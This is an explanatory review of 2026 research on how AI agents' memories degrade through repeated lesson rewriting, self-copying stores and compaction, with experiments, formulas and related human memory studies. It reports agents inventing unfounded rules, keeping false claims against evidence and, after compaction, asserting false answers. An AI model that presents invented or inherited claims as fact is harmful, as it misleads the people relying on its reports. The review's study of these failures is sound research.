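After each task or batch of tasks, an agent that consolidates its experience reads its existing lessons along with what has just happened, and writes a revised set that the next revision starts from. If one revision drops a condition from a lesson or adds an untrue rule, later revisions build on the faulty version, and the episodes that could expose the fault may no longer be in the input.

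Even rare losses add up. If each revision had a 99 percent chance of keeping a particular condition (an invented figure), the chance that it would still be there after 100 revisions would be about 37 percent.

### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether lessons get worse even when the experience behind them is sound. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees coloured grids before and after a change and must work out the rule. They picked 19 that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, then had the model write lessons from the correct solutions, so any bad lesson had to come from the writing.

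Accuracy stayed at or near 100 percent when each update covered all 19 puzzles at once (an appendix gives 18 of 19). When the model instead revised its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6 percent) after ten rounds. The abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but this appears to be the success rate.

The gap was smaller over ten repeats, with average accuracy of 70.0 percent when updates covered the whole set of puzzles and 55.8 percent when they came after every puzzle. Part of the original fall was probably luck, because a model that solves a puzzle once won't necessarily solve it every time.

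A larger test that allows for this used the 33 puzzles GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory. The model's average accuracy on these was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. This 20-point loss is a fairer estimate of the damage than the fall from 100 to 52.6 percent.

The first round also brought a change that the average doesn't show. After that round, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, and after the tenth round it failed 13 in all ten. Bad luck can't explain this, because a model with a 50 percent chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. Since the average hardly moved in the first round, the model must have become more reliable on the other 22 puzzles, which it solved about 83 percent of the time. The lessons apparently helped the model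 with the puzzles they fitted and made it worse at the rest.

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, lessons from 8 past episodes raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 0.20 to 0.64, but with lessons from 128 episodes the rate was back at 0.20. It did not fall like this when the model was given the episodes themselves. Removing a single lesson from one WebShop memory raised the success rate, because that lesson had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

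Padding the puzzle prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the amount of text was not the main problem.

### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms: the model groups unrelated episodes, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, or fits a lesson too closely to the examples it has seen.

The grouping errors arose partly because lessons were written too soon. The puzzles belonged to six families, each with its own way of choosing which objects to change. A model that was free to store solved puzzles needed 71 updates, covering 568 examples, before its store included all six families. A model that had to write lessons after every eight examples often merged different families. For instance, one lesson about objects inside a frame included a shape-matching step and a colouring step from two other families.

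Losing the conditions on when a lesson applies did the most visible damage in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then revised them 200 times as new episodes arrived. Some chores require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons included an instruction to always light the target with the lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test chores involved one. The revisions had also removed useful advice, such as that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

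An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final revised ones, and 19 with no memory. A stronger model might have done less damage when revising the lessons. In a similar run, a single revision merged 50 lessons into one, cutting the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960, and the agent's score fell from 37 to 24.

The desk-lamp instruction became untrue by losing its condition, "if the task calls for a lamp".

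The memory overfitted when the model saw the same 19 puzzles ten times. It shrank to one lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then set a new puzzle that only required erasing everything of one colour. GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without memory, but with the lesson it mistook the coloured object for a frame and got none right.

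Some rules had no basis in any puzzle. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers also showed the model its failed attempts, hoping that it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it invented a rule for straightening the strokes of letter-like shapes and wrote two versions of it. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that kept appearing in the failed solutions. The log of those attempts was accurate, but the model had mistaken the repeated line for a deliberate technique.

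### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do at each update. The model received one solved example at a time for 400 updates, then attempted 50 new puzzles from the same families. Its accuracy without memory was 38.6 percent.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
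| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well raised the gain to 26.8 points. These figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step, since hiding the earlier lessons added another 20 points. The 6.8-point gain is also no larger than the standard deviation of the 43.2 percent result over ten runs, and the researchers don't report a standard deviation for the restricted versions.

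They attribute the last gap, between 70.0 and 76.6 percent, to information lost when the model first turns an example into a lesson. But the 76.6 percent comes from examples that included solution code. With examples described in words, accuracy was 70.4 percent, almost the same as with the hidden lessons, so the format of the examples may account for most of the gap.

Hiding the earlier lessons isn't a practical remedy. When the model received eight examples per update, it scored 58 percent after 200 updates with the earlier lessons visible and 56 percent with them hidden. With the lessons hidden, it also couldn't avoid repeating itself, and it wrote nearly five times as many entries, which eventually exceeded the context window.

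Two simpler changes look more useful. One is to let the model delete lessons but not reword them, which helped at both batch sizes. The other is to wait longer between updates. When the model could freely rewrite its lessons, accuracy was 59.0 percent if it did so after every 32 examples and 43.2 percent if it did so after every example. A larger batch gives the model more evidence of which examples belong together.

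### An empty pot that stayed full

A false statement can survive a rewrite even when the evidence against it is in the same input. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call the survival of false claims from one version of a memory to the next "self-consistency bias". Their agent has a single running summary, which the model rewrites after each action.

In one example, the old summary placed the agent in a bathroom and stated that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The new observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the room but kept the claim about the substance. It repeated that claim over several more updates, despite further observations that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared without any correction. A later summary also put the agent in the wrong room again.

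The researchers picked this one episode after seeing it, so it can't show how common the problem is. The agent ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is tiny by current standards.

The researchers also trained the model with four extra objectives, separately and together. One penalised the model if a small change to the old summary caused a large change in its internal representation of the new one. This penalty might be expected to limit inherited errors, and it raised scores on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict rewards raised them slightly more, to 49.0. But Choi and colleagues didn't count false claims before and after training, so the higher scores don't show that the summaries became more accurate. They also warn that a model can reduce inherited errors by discarding more of its history, including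 true facts.

### Coding agents in charge of their own memory

To test whether the decline came from software that forces a memory update after every task, Zhang and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenCode, the open-source coding agent, and let it inspect, revise and delete its memory freely. Each of four models ran with its maximum reasoning budget and attempted 50 puzzles at each test.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
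|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four declined from their peak. According to the table's caption, they all ended at or below their no-memory score, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its own. Its memory still helped after 400 updates, but less than after 64, when it scored best.

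Comparing a final score with the best of several exaggerates any decline, because even scores that only fluctuate have a peak. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. A test of seven published memory systems has the same weakness. Each system declined from its peak in at least one setting, but a final score can't exceed the peak, so this measure can only show a decline or no change. Three of the four coding agents fell to or below their scores without memory, which is harder to dismiss as fluctuation, though each puzzle is worth 2 points and the researchers report no repeat runs.

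An automatic search for better instructions repaired some of the damage from bad lessons without correcting the lessons themselves. On puzzles where repeated updates had lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy to 47.9 percent, the new instructions raised it to 66.3 percent. They made the model rely less on the lessons by telling it to treat any lesson as a tentative hint, work from the puzzle's own examples first, and ignore any lesson that conflicted with them.

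### Logs compared with lessons

If writing lessons loses information, an agent might do better with the episodes alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, with three or four models on each. In 7 of the 10 comparisons, the model did better with all its past episodes than with lessons written by any of the methods tested. On ALFWorld, for example, GPT-5.4-mini completed 90 percent of tasks with the episodes and at most 85 percent with lessons. Lessons worked better for two models on AppWorld and one on WebShop.

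To save space, a model had first summarised each of these episodes separately, so the comparison is between single-episode summaries and lessons that combine many episodes. It suggests that combining episodes is riskier than shortening them one at a time.

When the puzzle-solving model could choose between storing solved examples, deleting them and writing lessons, it stored many examples and wrote few lessons. Using the examples alone worked about as well as using both, while using the lessons alone was no better than having no memory. According to the abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. A table of ten repeated runs shows no such advantage. With one example per update, the agents with a choice scored 49.0 percent and those that had to consolidate scored 43.2, but with eight examples the scores were 39.8 and 47.8. It isn't clear whether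 the agents with a choice could use their stored examples in those runs.

### A fault that returns through the log

Keeping the logs doesn't fully protect an agent from its old lessons, because the lessons influence what goes into the logs. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty lesson shapes an action, the log records the action, and the model later draws a new lesson with the same fault from the log. Deleting the original lesson doesn't end the cycle, because the log still contains the actions it shaped.

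At the invented bakery, the agent might write the lesson "The mill delivers on Thursdays" and then order butter for every Thursday. If the owner deletes the lesson a month later, the log still contains four Thursday butter orders. A model looking for patterns in the log could infer that Thursday is delivery day.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping logs of past tasks but not the lessons a model draws from them. Before each task, their software looks up how similar tasks went. It then either gives the model the relevant logs or has the model write guidance for this one task, such as a plan based on successes or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses between these options according to what worked before, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write guidance. Afterwards, the software saves the log and the outcome and deletes the guidance.

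In one illustrative example, an agent has to heat an egg. An earlier attempt to heat a tomato failed because the agent wasn't holding it. The model writes a rule that the agent must hold an object before heating it, and the agent picks up the egg, heats it and puts it on the table. The rule then disappears, but the successful attempt stays in the log.

The researchers tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which gave nine combinations. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, agents using it completed 59.9 percent of new tasks on average. The average was 53.5 percent with retrieved logs alone, 49.0 percent with stored lessons alone, and 49.3 percent with both logs and lessons.

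The design scored highest in seven of the nine combinations. The two exceptions both involved Gemma-4-31B-it. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes reflections on its failures, scored 98.0 percent to the design's 97.3. On ScienceWorld, storing both logs and lessons scored 56.3 percent to the design's 54.1. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

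A more direct test had the model write guidance in the same way but varied whether the software deleted or saved it.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance deleted | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Deleting it was better every time, and much better for Llama-4-Scout, which was generally the weakest of the three models.

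The design seems sensitive to its settings. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 54.0 percent on WebShop with the design and 50.7 percent when it only retrieved logs. Wang and colleagues also tried eight other values across three settings: how many logs to retrieve, how many past outcomes to consult, and how quickly old outcomes lose weight. All eight scored between 44.7 and 50.0 percent, below plain retrieval. A developer who adopted the design without finding good settings might gain nothing from it.

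The results show that discarding lessons can help, but they don't show that it helps by breaking the cycle. The guidance affects what the agent does, and the log of those actions stays in memory, so a fault can still come back after the lessons are discarded. Saved lessons may also do harm simply because the agent keeps applying them to tasks they don't fit.

The evidence for the cycle itself is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate of tasks that used it was at least 5 percentage points lower than that of tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from logs of tasks that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because a lesson retrieved mainly for hard tasks will look harmful, and so will new lessons drawn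 from those tasks. The researchers say they haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs, and they don't report how many lessons were in each group.

### The case for writing lessons

Despite their results, Zhang and colleagues don't think agents can rely on logs forever. Logs grow without limit, and they are hard to apply to new situations because each one shows how the agent handled a single situation, leaving the model to work out which parts apply to the next. A good lesson can cover a situation unlike any of the earlier ones. They recommend keeping the episodes as evidence and writing lessons selectively, after enough related episodes have accumulated.

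In a small test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons for AppWorld, one correct and one with a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks with the correct lessons, with the wrong ones and with none. It completed 40 percent of the tasks with the correct lessons, 23 percent with none and 20 percent with the wrong ones. The last two results differ by about one task, so most of the harm here came from lacking a useful lesson and little came from the false one. However, the test lasted only one round, so a false lesson had no chance to influence later ones.

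Checking lessons before saving them gave mixed results. On WebShop, when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. Adding the approved lessons to the design that normally discards lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Wang and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for either result. The drop suggests that a lesson can pass a check and still be wrong for the task at hand.

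## Mathematical models of a store the agent fills itself

A memory store can fill with errors even if the agent never rewrites or deletes a record. The agent answers a question from some old records and saves the answer as a new record, which it may read when it answers later questions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this loop and compares it with thousands of runs of real language models.

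### The copy function

In the experiments, each store began with ten records about one invented fact, such as a figure for a fictional company called Baldrix Holdings. In the main test, nine of the ten gave a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of a run's 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, the agent used them to answer a question about the fact, and the software added the answer to the store. The prompt included no warning that a record might be wrong.

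The model uses three quantities:

- $f$, the share of the store's records that are false;
- $k$, the number of records the agent reads at each step, here eight;
- $\gamma$, the copy function, which gives the chance of a false answer for each possible fraction of false records among the $k$.

Chen and colleagues measured the copy function by counting. For example, they took all the steps at which three of the eight records were false and recorded how often the answer was false. Averaging over the random draws gives $\gamma_{eff}(f)$, the chance of a false answer when a share $f$ of the whole store is false. The false share then changes, on average, by

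$\dfrac{df}{dt} = \dfrac{\gamma_{eff}(f) - f}{n}$

per step, where $n$ is the number of records in the store. (The paper's introduction calls $n$ the number of records retrieved, but its later definitions and arithmetic only fit the size of the store.) The false share rises if the agent gives false answers more often than the store's current share, and falls if it gives them less often. In a store of 100 records with 30 false ones, an agent that answers falsely 40 percent of the time raises the share by about 0.1 percentage points per step. As the store grows, each new record matters less.

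The same reasoning shows when a rare falsehood will spread. Suppose that one of the $n$ records is false. The agent reads it with probability $k/n$ and, having read it, repeats it with probability $\gamma(1/k)$. The false share stays level if the next record is false with probability $1/n$, the current share:

$\gamma(1/k) \times \dfrac{k}{n} = \dfrac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma(1/k) = \dfrac{1}{k}$

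When the agent retrieves eight records per step, a lone falsehood spreads on average if the agent repeats it more than 12.5 percent of the times it reads it. This result assumes that retrieval is random, that each step adds one record, that no records are deleted, and that the agent never makes the false statement without having read it.

To test the threshold on real facts, Chen and colleagues used the capitals of 36 places from Wikidata, with one false record in ten at the start. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. However, they measured copying in the same runs they were predicting, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

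### The ceiling and what verified records do to it

Because nothing leaves the store, the true records present at the start are still there at the end. This limits how false the store can become. If the agent writes $w$ records at each of $T$ steps and every one is false, and someone also adds $R$ verified true records, the false share reaches

$f_{max} = \dfrac{\text{initial false records} + Tw}{\text{initial records} + Tw + R}$

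In the main test, the store started with 10 records, 9 of them false, and the agent wrote one record at each of 150 steps. With no verified records, the ceiling on the share of false records is $(9 + 150)/(10 + 150) = 159/160$, or 99.4 percent. With 40 verified records (a number chosen here for illustration), it falls to $159/200$, or 79.5 percent.

Those 40 records would greatly change what the agent sees. At the first ceiling, a random draw of eight records includes the one true record only 5 percent of the time. At the second, about 85 percent of draws include at least one true record, but false records still outnumber true ones in a typical draw, so the agent may keep copying the majority.

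The experiment kept every true record in the store, but agents still gave wrong answers because the true records had become hard to find among the false ones. In stores that were 90 percent false, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly on 18.8 percent of single attempts. When it made eight attempts, each with a new draw, at least one was correct for 62.5 percent of the stores. A low score on a single attempt can therefore make a fact seem lost when it is still in the store. The extra attempts help a user only if there is another way to tell which of the eight answers is right.

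### Why the average misleads

Chen and colleagues first tested five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three invented facts, starting each run with nine in ten records false. Of the 15 runs, 8 ended with less than 31 percent of records false and 7 with more than 51 percent. When they repeated the test with 44 new facts, 173 of 220 runs ended above 51 percent, 39 ended below 31 percent and only 8 ended in between.

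The average false share in the larger test was 79.2 percent, but only 8.2 percent of runs ended within 10 points of that figure. A clearer example is a set of 20 runs with Gemma that started with one false record in ten. Half of them ended with more than half their records false. The average false share was 45.9 percent, but no run ended between 31 and 51 percent.

Two of the runs that started with nine false records ended very differently, although Gemma's first draw in both contained seven false records out of eight. In one run, Gemma still gave the true figure in its first answer. It gave the true figure in 148 of 150 answers, and the store ended 6.9 percent false. In the other, its first answer repeated the false figure, as did 146 of its 150 answers overall, and the store ended 99.4 percent false.

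The gap appears because the chance of copying grows with the number of false records the agent reads. Each false answer makes another false answer more likely, and each true answer makes one less likely. A simulated agent that gave false answers 30 percent of the time, whatever it read, ended in the gap in 113 of 300 runs.

This feedback also limits what the drift equation can predict. When nine in ten records were false at the start, four of the five models gave a smaller share of false answers than the store's share of false records. The equation therefore predicted that their stores would become cleaner, but most of their runs in the larger test ended mostly false. Simulating individual runs with the measured copy function works better, provided the measurement covers enough facts. The function measured on three facts predicted that 8.5 percent of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but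 68.2 percent did. Measuring it on the 44 facts raised the prediction to 61.4 percent and brought the predictions for all five models within about 9 points of the actual results.

Larger models had the same problem. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o ended mostly false, or 85 percent overall. The researchers had predicted less than 50 percent. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 78.6 percent for "frontier scale", but that figure matches the results for the five smaller models (173 of 220 runs), so 85 percent is correct. Both larger models are now well behind the frontier, so the test can't show how current ones would behave.

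### Verifying early

A verified record helps more in a small store, because adding one true record to a store of $n$ records multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$. If 15 verified records arrive before the agent has written anything, the false share drops from 90 to 36 percent. If they arrive after the agent has written 150 false answers, it drops only from 99.4 to 90.9 percent. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but in the first case the agent reads a mostly true store from the start and may never write those false answers.

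Chen and colleagues tested three schedules with the same number of verified records. Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs, so a single run changes it by almost 7 points. Without any verified records, 47 percent of runs ended with a mostly false store.

| Verified records | Ended mostly false, all added early | Spread evenly | All added late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
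| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding five records early may have helped, but adding 45 late had no measurable benefit. The exact percentages aren't reliable because they come from only three invented facts. With 44 facts and no verification, 79 percent of runs ended mostly false, rather than 47 percent.

Early verification again had an advantage in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule. With 45 verified records, stores reached an average of 58.7 percent of their ceiling when the records came early, 66.6 percent when they were evenly spread, and 77.3 percent when they came late. The order was the same with 75 and 120 records.

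The direction of a run also seems to be set very early. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps matched the outcome. The researchers first attributed this to the store's small size at that point, but their own calculation showed that, given the store's size, a run could still reach either extreme until step 49. They have no other explanation.

For the invented bakery, the model supports checking the flour date on Monday, before other notes build on it.

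### A gate that protects the majority

Without outside evidence, an agent can try to keep errors out of its store by checking each new answer against the existing records. Chen and colleagues tested a simple consistency gate, which saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just read. With all five models, the gate helped or did no harm when the records were mostly true at the start, but did harm or didn't help when they were mostly false, because it then admitted the falsehood and rejected any correction.

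The gate also removed the advantage of models that were better at resisting errors. On seven new facts, three models' stores were on average 72.9, 74.5 and 93.2 percent false without the gate. With the gate, all three stores were 99.4 percent false, almost exactly the ceiling.

These results apply to a gate whose only evidence is agreement with the store. Gates in working agents can also use a statement's age or the type of information it contains, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that those gates fail in the same way.

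### When source marks carry no information

The researchers also labelled each record with its origin, expecting the labels to make agents more careful. In stores where most records were false at the start, the labels improved the outcome for only two of the five models. One model's chance of copying a falsehood fell from 79.9 to 22.0 percent, but another's rose from 30.9 to 58.0 percent.

They then varied whether the labels matched the truth. Labels that pointed towards the true records led to better outcomes than scrambled ones, and misleading labels led to worse outcomes. Scrambled labels had the same wording but no information, yet their results were closer to those of misleading labels than accurate ones. In two further tests with partly accurate labels, the benefit did not simply increase with accuracy.

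An agent's answers in this loop are only as reliable as the records it reads, so the label "written by the agent" does little to distinguish true records from false ones. At the bakery, labels such as "from the supplier's email" and "assumed from past orders" would be more useful, because the supplier is more likely than the agent to know when the flour will ship.

### How far the results apply

Results for invented facts probably overstate the danger for facts a model learned in training. When every record the agent read was false, it repeated the falsehood every time for invented facts, 70 percent of the time for the real capitals it knew least about, and 41.1 percent of the time for the third of capitals it knew best. A supplier's delivery date is closer to an invented fact, because the model would not have learned it in training.

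The assumption of random retrieval matters even more, because most memory stores rank records by how well they match the question. Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with a ranking by similarity of meaning. The share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53 to 3 percent when one in ten of the starting records was false, but rose from 93 to 100 percent when nine in ten were.

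Similarity ranking kept returning the same records (in one check, the same eight on 59 of 59 consecutive steps), so new answers hardly affected what the agent read. A store therefore tended to stay as true or as false as it began. The ranking also couldn't favour true records over false ones, because they differed only in the answer, which the question didn't contain. This comparison covers only two models and ten facts, but it shows that the earlier percentages can't be applied to an ordinary memory store.

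The loop is also unusual, because few agents answer the same question 150 times and save every answer as a separate record. The closest real case may be a status note that an agent copies into its log each day without checking it.

### If records can be replaced

A different model applies when new records can replace old ones. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that holds at most four records per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most recent failure, and an earlier failure that has proved useful. A new attempt can replace one of these records but can't add a fifth.

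Suppose that at each update a sound record becomes faulty with probability at most $p$, and a faulty one becomes sound with probability at least $q$. In the long run, as many records must become faulty as become sound. If $e$ is the faulty share and both limits are reached exactly, then

$(1-e)p = eq, \quad \text{so} \quad e = \dfrac{p}{p+q}$

This is the highest the long-run share can be. If $p$ is 2 percent and $q$ is 8 percent, both invented values, the maximum is 20 percent and a fault lasts 12.5 updates on average. The starting share eventually stops affecting the result, so an average is meaningful here. In the store that never deletes anything, runs with the same starting share can end at opposite extremes.

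The formula requires a limit $p$ that holds no matter how many faulty records already exist. If faulty records help to produce new ones, as they do in the copying loop, $p$ has to be high enough to cover the worst case, and the formula then guarantees very little. Yang and colleagues count a record as faulty if it gets credit for successes it did not cause, whether or not it contains a false statement. They acknowledge that measuring the two probabilities would require running tasks with and without each record.

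They did test the memory's resistance to useless entries by making 10 percent of the first round's records irrelevant noise and running ten rounds of training. At the end, noise made up 0.15 percent of their memory and 1.02 percent of the memory in a rival design that keeps every attempt. Their success rate was 82.0 percent, and the rival's was 79.2 percent. The rival's share of noise presumably fell mostly because new records diluted it.

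*Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes a similar balance in a memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Flawed plans enter the memory when the agent writes a bad plan or when an experiment with an old plan fails. They leave when the agent reuses them and a check finds the fault. More experimentation makes the share of flawed plans settle faster but doesn't change the level it settles at. In this design, a flawed plan that the agent never reuses gets no such check.

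### What one compaction can preserve

The models above treat records as whole items that are copied, kept or replaced. Compaction also shortens them, and Tirmazi and colleagues prove how much a single compaction must keep. They compare compaction to a standard computer science problem in which Alice knows some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question that Alice didn't know in advance and has to answer it from her message alone. The history corresponds to Alice's data and the summary to her message.

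Their main theorem is that the smallest summary needed to answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message needed to do so. The short proof is that any way of writing and reading summaries is also a way for Alice and Bob to communicate with the same errors, and vice versa. The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question.

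For example, suppose an agent lists the outside software packages that a program uses, and a user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. If the agent must be able to answer every such question correctly from its summary, the summary needs about as much space as the original list. A better prompt or model can't reduce this minimum. The theorem shows only that no summary can be shorter, not that a language model can write one that short.

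A second theorem shows that selecting pieces of the history can take more space than generating new text. Suppose there are 1,024 possible files, and the agent must later name exactly the ones it opened. Keeping the names takes 10 bits per opened file, or 10,240 bits if it opened all of them. A generated list of yes-or-no marks, one per possible file, takes 1,024 bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues used these results to test Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the conversation and told the model it would only have to say whether a given address was among them. The summaries were about 14,000 bits, slightly less than one bit per address. In three trials of 200 questions each, the model then answered 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its input, it was wrong about 2 percent of the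 time.

A Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly but sometimes wrongly reports an item as present, would have been wrong on about a third of the questions at the same size. Even a theoretically perfect method would have been wrong on about a quarter, so most of the loss, but not all of it, was avoidable in principle. The test covers one service and one task, and the task suits specialised data structures much better than prose.

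The summaries included a note that the list didn't fit, and described the kinds of address in it instead, such as fake payment pages. Using this description, the model wrongly claimed in one trial that 4 percent of the addresses missing from the list had been on it, and in another trial 48 percent. In the second trial, the loss of detail led to many false statements even though it was disclosed in the summary.

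### Repeated compaction

The theorems cover one compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that this is the most favourable case, since a later compaction works from the earlier summary and can't recover what that summary lost. They don't determine how quickly errors grow with each further compaction, so their theory can't yet predict the decline measured in experiments with repeated rewriting.

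The theorems also require that the questions don't depend on the summary, but in a working agent they often do. For example, the agent whose summary dropped "Tom" from its list of candidates never asked about Tom again. A theory of repeated compaction would have to include this effect as well as the copying that Chen and colleagues measured.

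## Human source errors and circular citation

People also mistake their own guesses for things they learned elsewhere, and repeat claims until the repetition looks like evidence. Psychologists have studied how this happens in one person's memory, and other researchers have traced it through medical journals and hospital notes. Some researchers who build agents have borrowed the psychologists' terms, although human memory and an agent's records differ in important ways.

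### How people judge where a memory came from

Someone who remembers locking the front door may only have thought about locking it. Working out where a memory came from is called source monitoring, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account of it. People infer a memory's source from qualities such as sounds, colours, place, time and emotion, because the memory has no label identifying its source. A person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. People can also reason more slowly, by looking for other memories that support the first or asking whether the event is plausible. They make mistakes when the details are sparse or ambiguous.

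Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought. In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of real events usually have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events usually have more traces of the thinking that produced them. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one.

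### Recalling a word and being shown it

In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) had students learn 36 common words, each with a cue. Over ten rounds, the students saw each word 2, 5 or 8 times, and had to write it down from its cue alone 2, 5 or 8 times. The researchers used every combination, so a student might see one word twice and have to recall it eight times. Then, without warning, they asked 20 students to estimate how often they had been shown each word, and another 20 how often they had been asked to recall it.

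The more often students had recalled a word, the more often they thought they had been shown it. The published statistics imply that the number of recalls explained about 1.6 times as much of the variation in these estimates as the number of times the word was shown. Students had 3 seconds to recall each word and only 2 to read it, which may have strengthened the effect.

A student who writes a word down also sees it on the page, so seeing the written answers might have caused the confusion. A second experiment tested this with 40 students in four groups. One group wrote the words as before, another silently recalled them and only ticked whether they could remember them, a third pictured them, and a fourth saw the words again and pictured them. Silent recall and picturing also raised the estimates, but generally by less than writing did. An agent's notes resemble the written condition because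 the model later receives its own words as input.

These students misjudged how often they had seen a word, but they had seen every word at least twice. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, showed that people can also remember doing something they never did. Participants heard instructions such as "Break the toothpick", and performed or imagined some of the actions. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions one, three or five times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to falsely remember performing it in the first session. This happened even with actions that nobody had mentioned in that session.

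Imagining an action once is sometimes enough to make a person remember doing it. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined various actions, including the one in the title. Two weeks later, some remembered performing actions they had only imagined, including bizarre ones.

*Monitoring What Is Real* reports that healthy participants mistook their own thoughts or words for something from outside more often than the reverse. They were also less accurate about words they had only thought than about words they had spoken.

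### The same kind of test with language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a task based on the human experiments. The user supplied either both words of a pair or only the first, and the model made up the second if it was missing. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

When the question came right after the pair, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came after a block of 10 or 20 pairs and they got no feedback on their answers, they correctly identified 76.3 percent of the user's words but only 38.5 percent of their own, and credited the rest of their own to the user. One model credited all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. In the delayed test, a model's stated confidence was barely related to whether its answer was right.

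This looks like the human tendency to credit thoughts to an outside source, but most of the models could hardly tell the two sources apart and simply answered "external" more often. Llama 3.3 70B was a notable exception. Ranjan and colleagues also compare the models with people, but they call the comparison qualitative because the human studies had different designs.

The test also measures something different in models than in people. Participants in the human studies can't look back at the list, but a model can if the list is still in its context window, so its mistake may be a failure to use text it already has. The researchers left the window at the software's default length, which may have cut off the start of the longer conversations. All six models are well behind current ones.

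### Stories passed along a chain

In serial reproduction, one person reads or hears something and reproduces it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compares it to the game of telephone. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method, and in a 1932 book he described what happened to a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". In the original, a young man refuses to join a war party, partly because his relatives don't know where he has gone. The tenth version in one chain omitted the ghosts from the plot and gave a false reason for his refusal, that he had an old mother at home who depended on him.

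Modern experiments have found similar changes. In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and two colleagues passed information about a disputed antibacterial chemical along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and they differed more and more from one chain to another.

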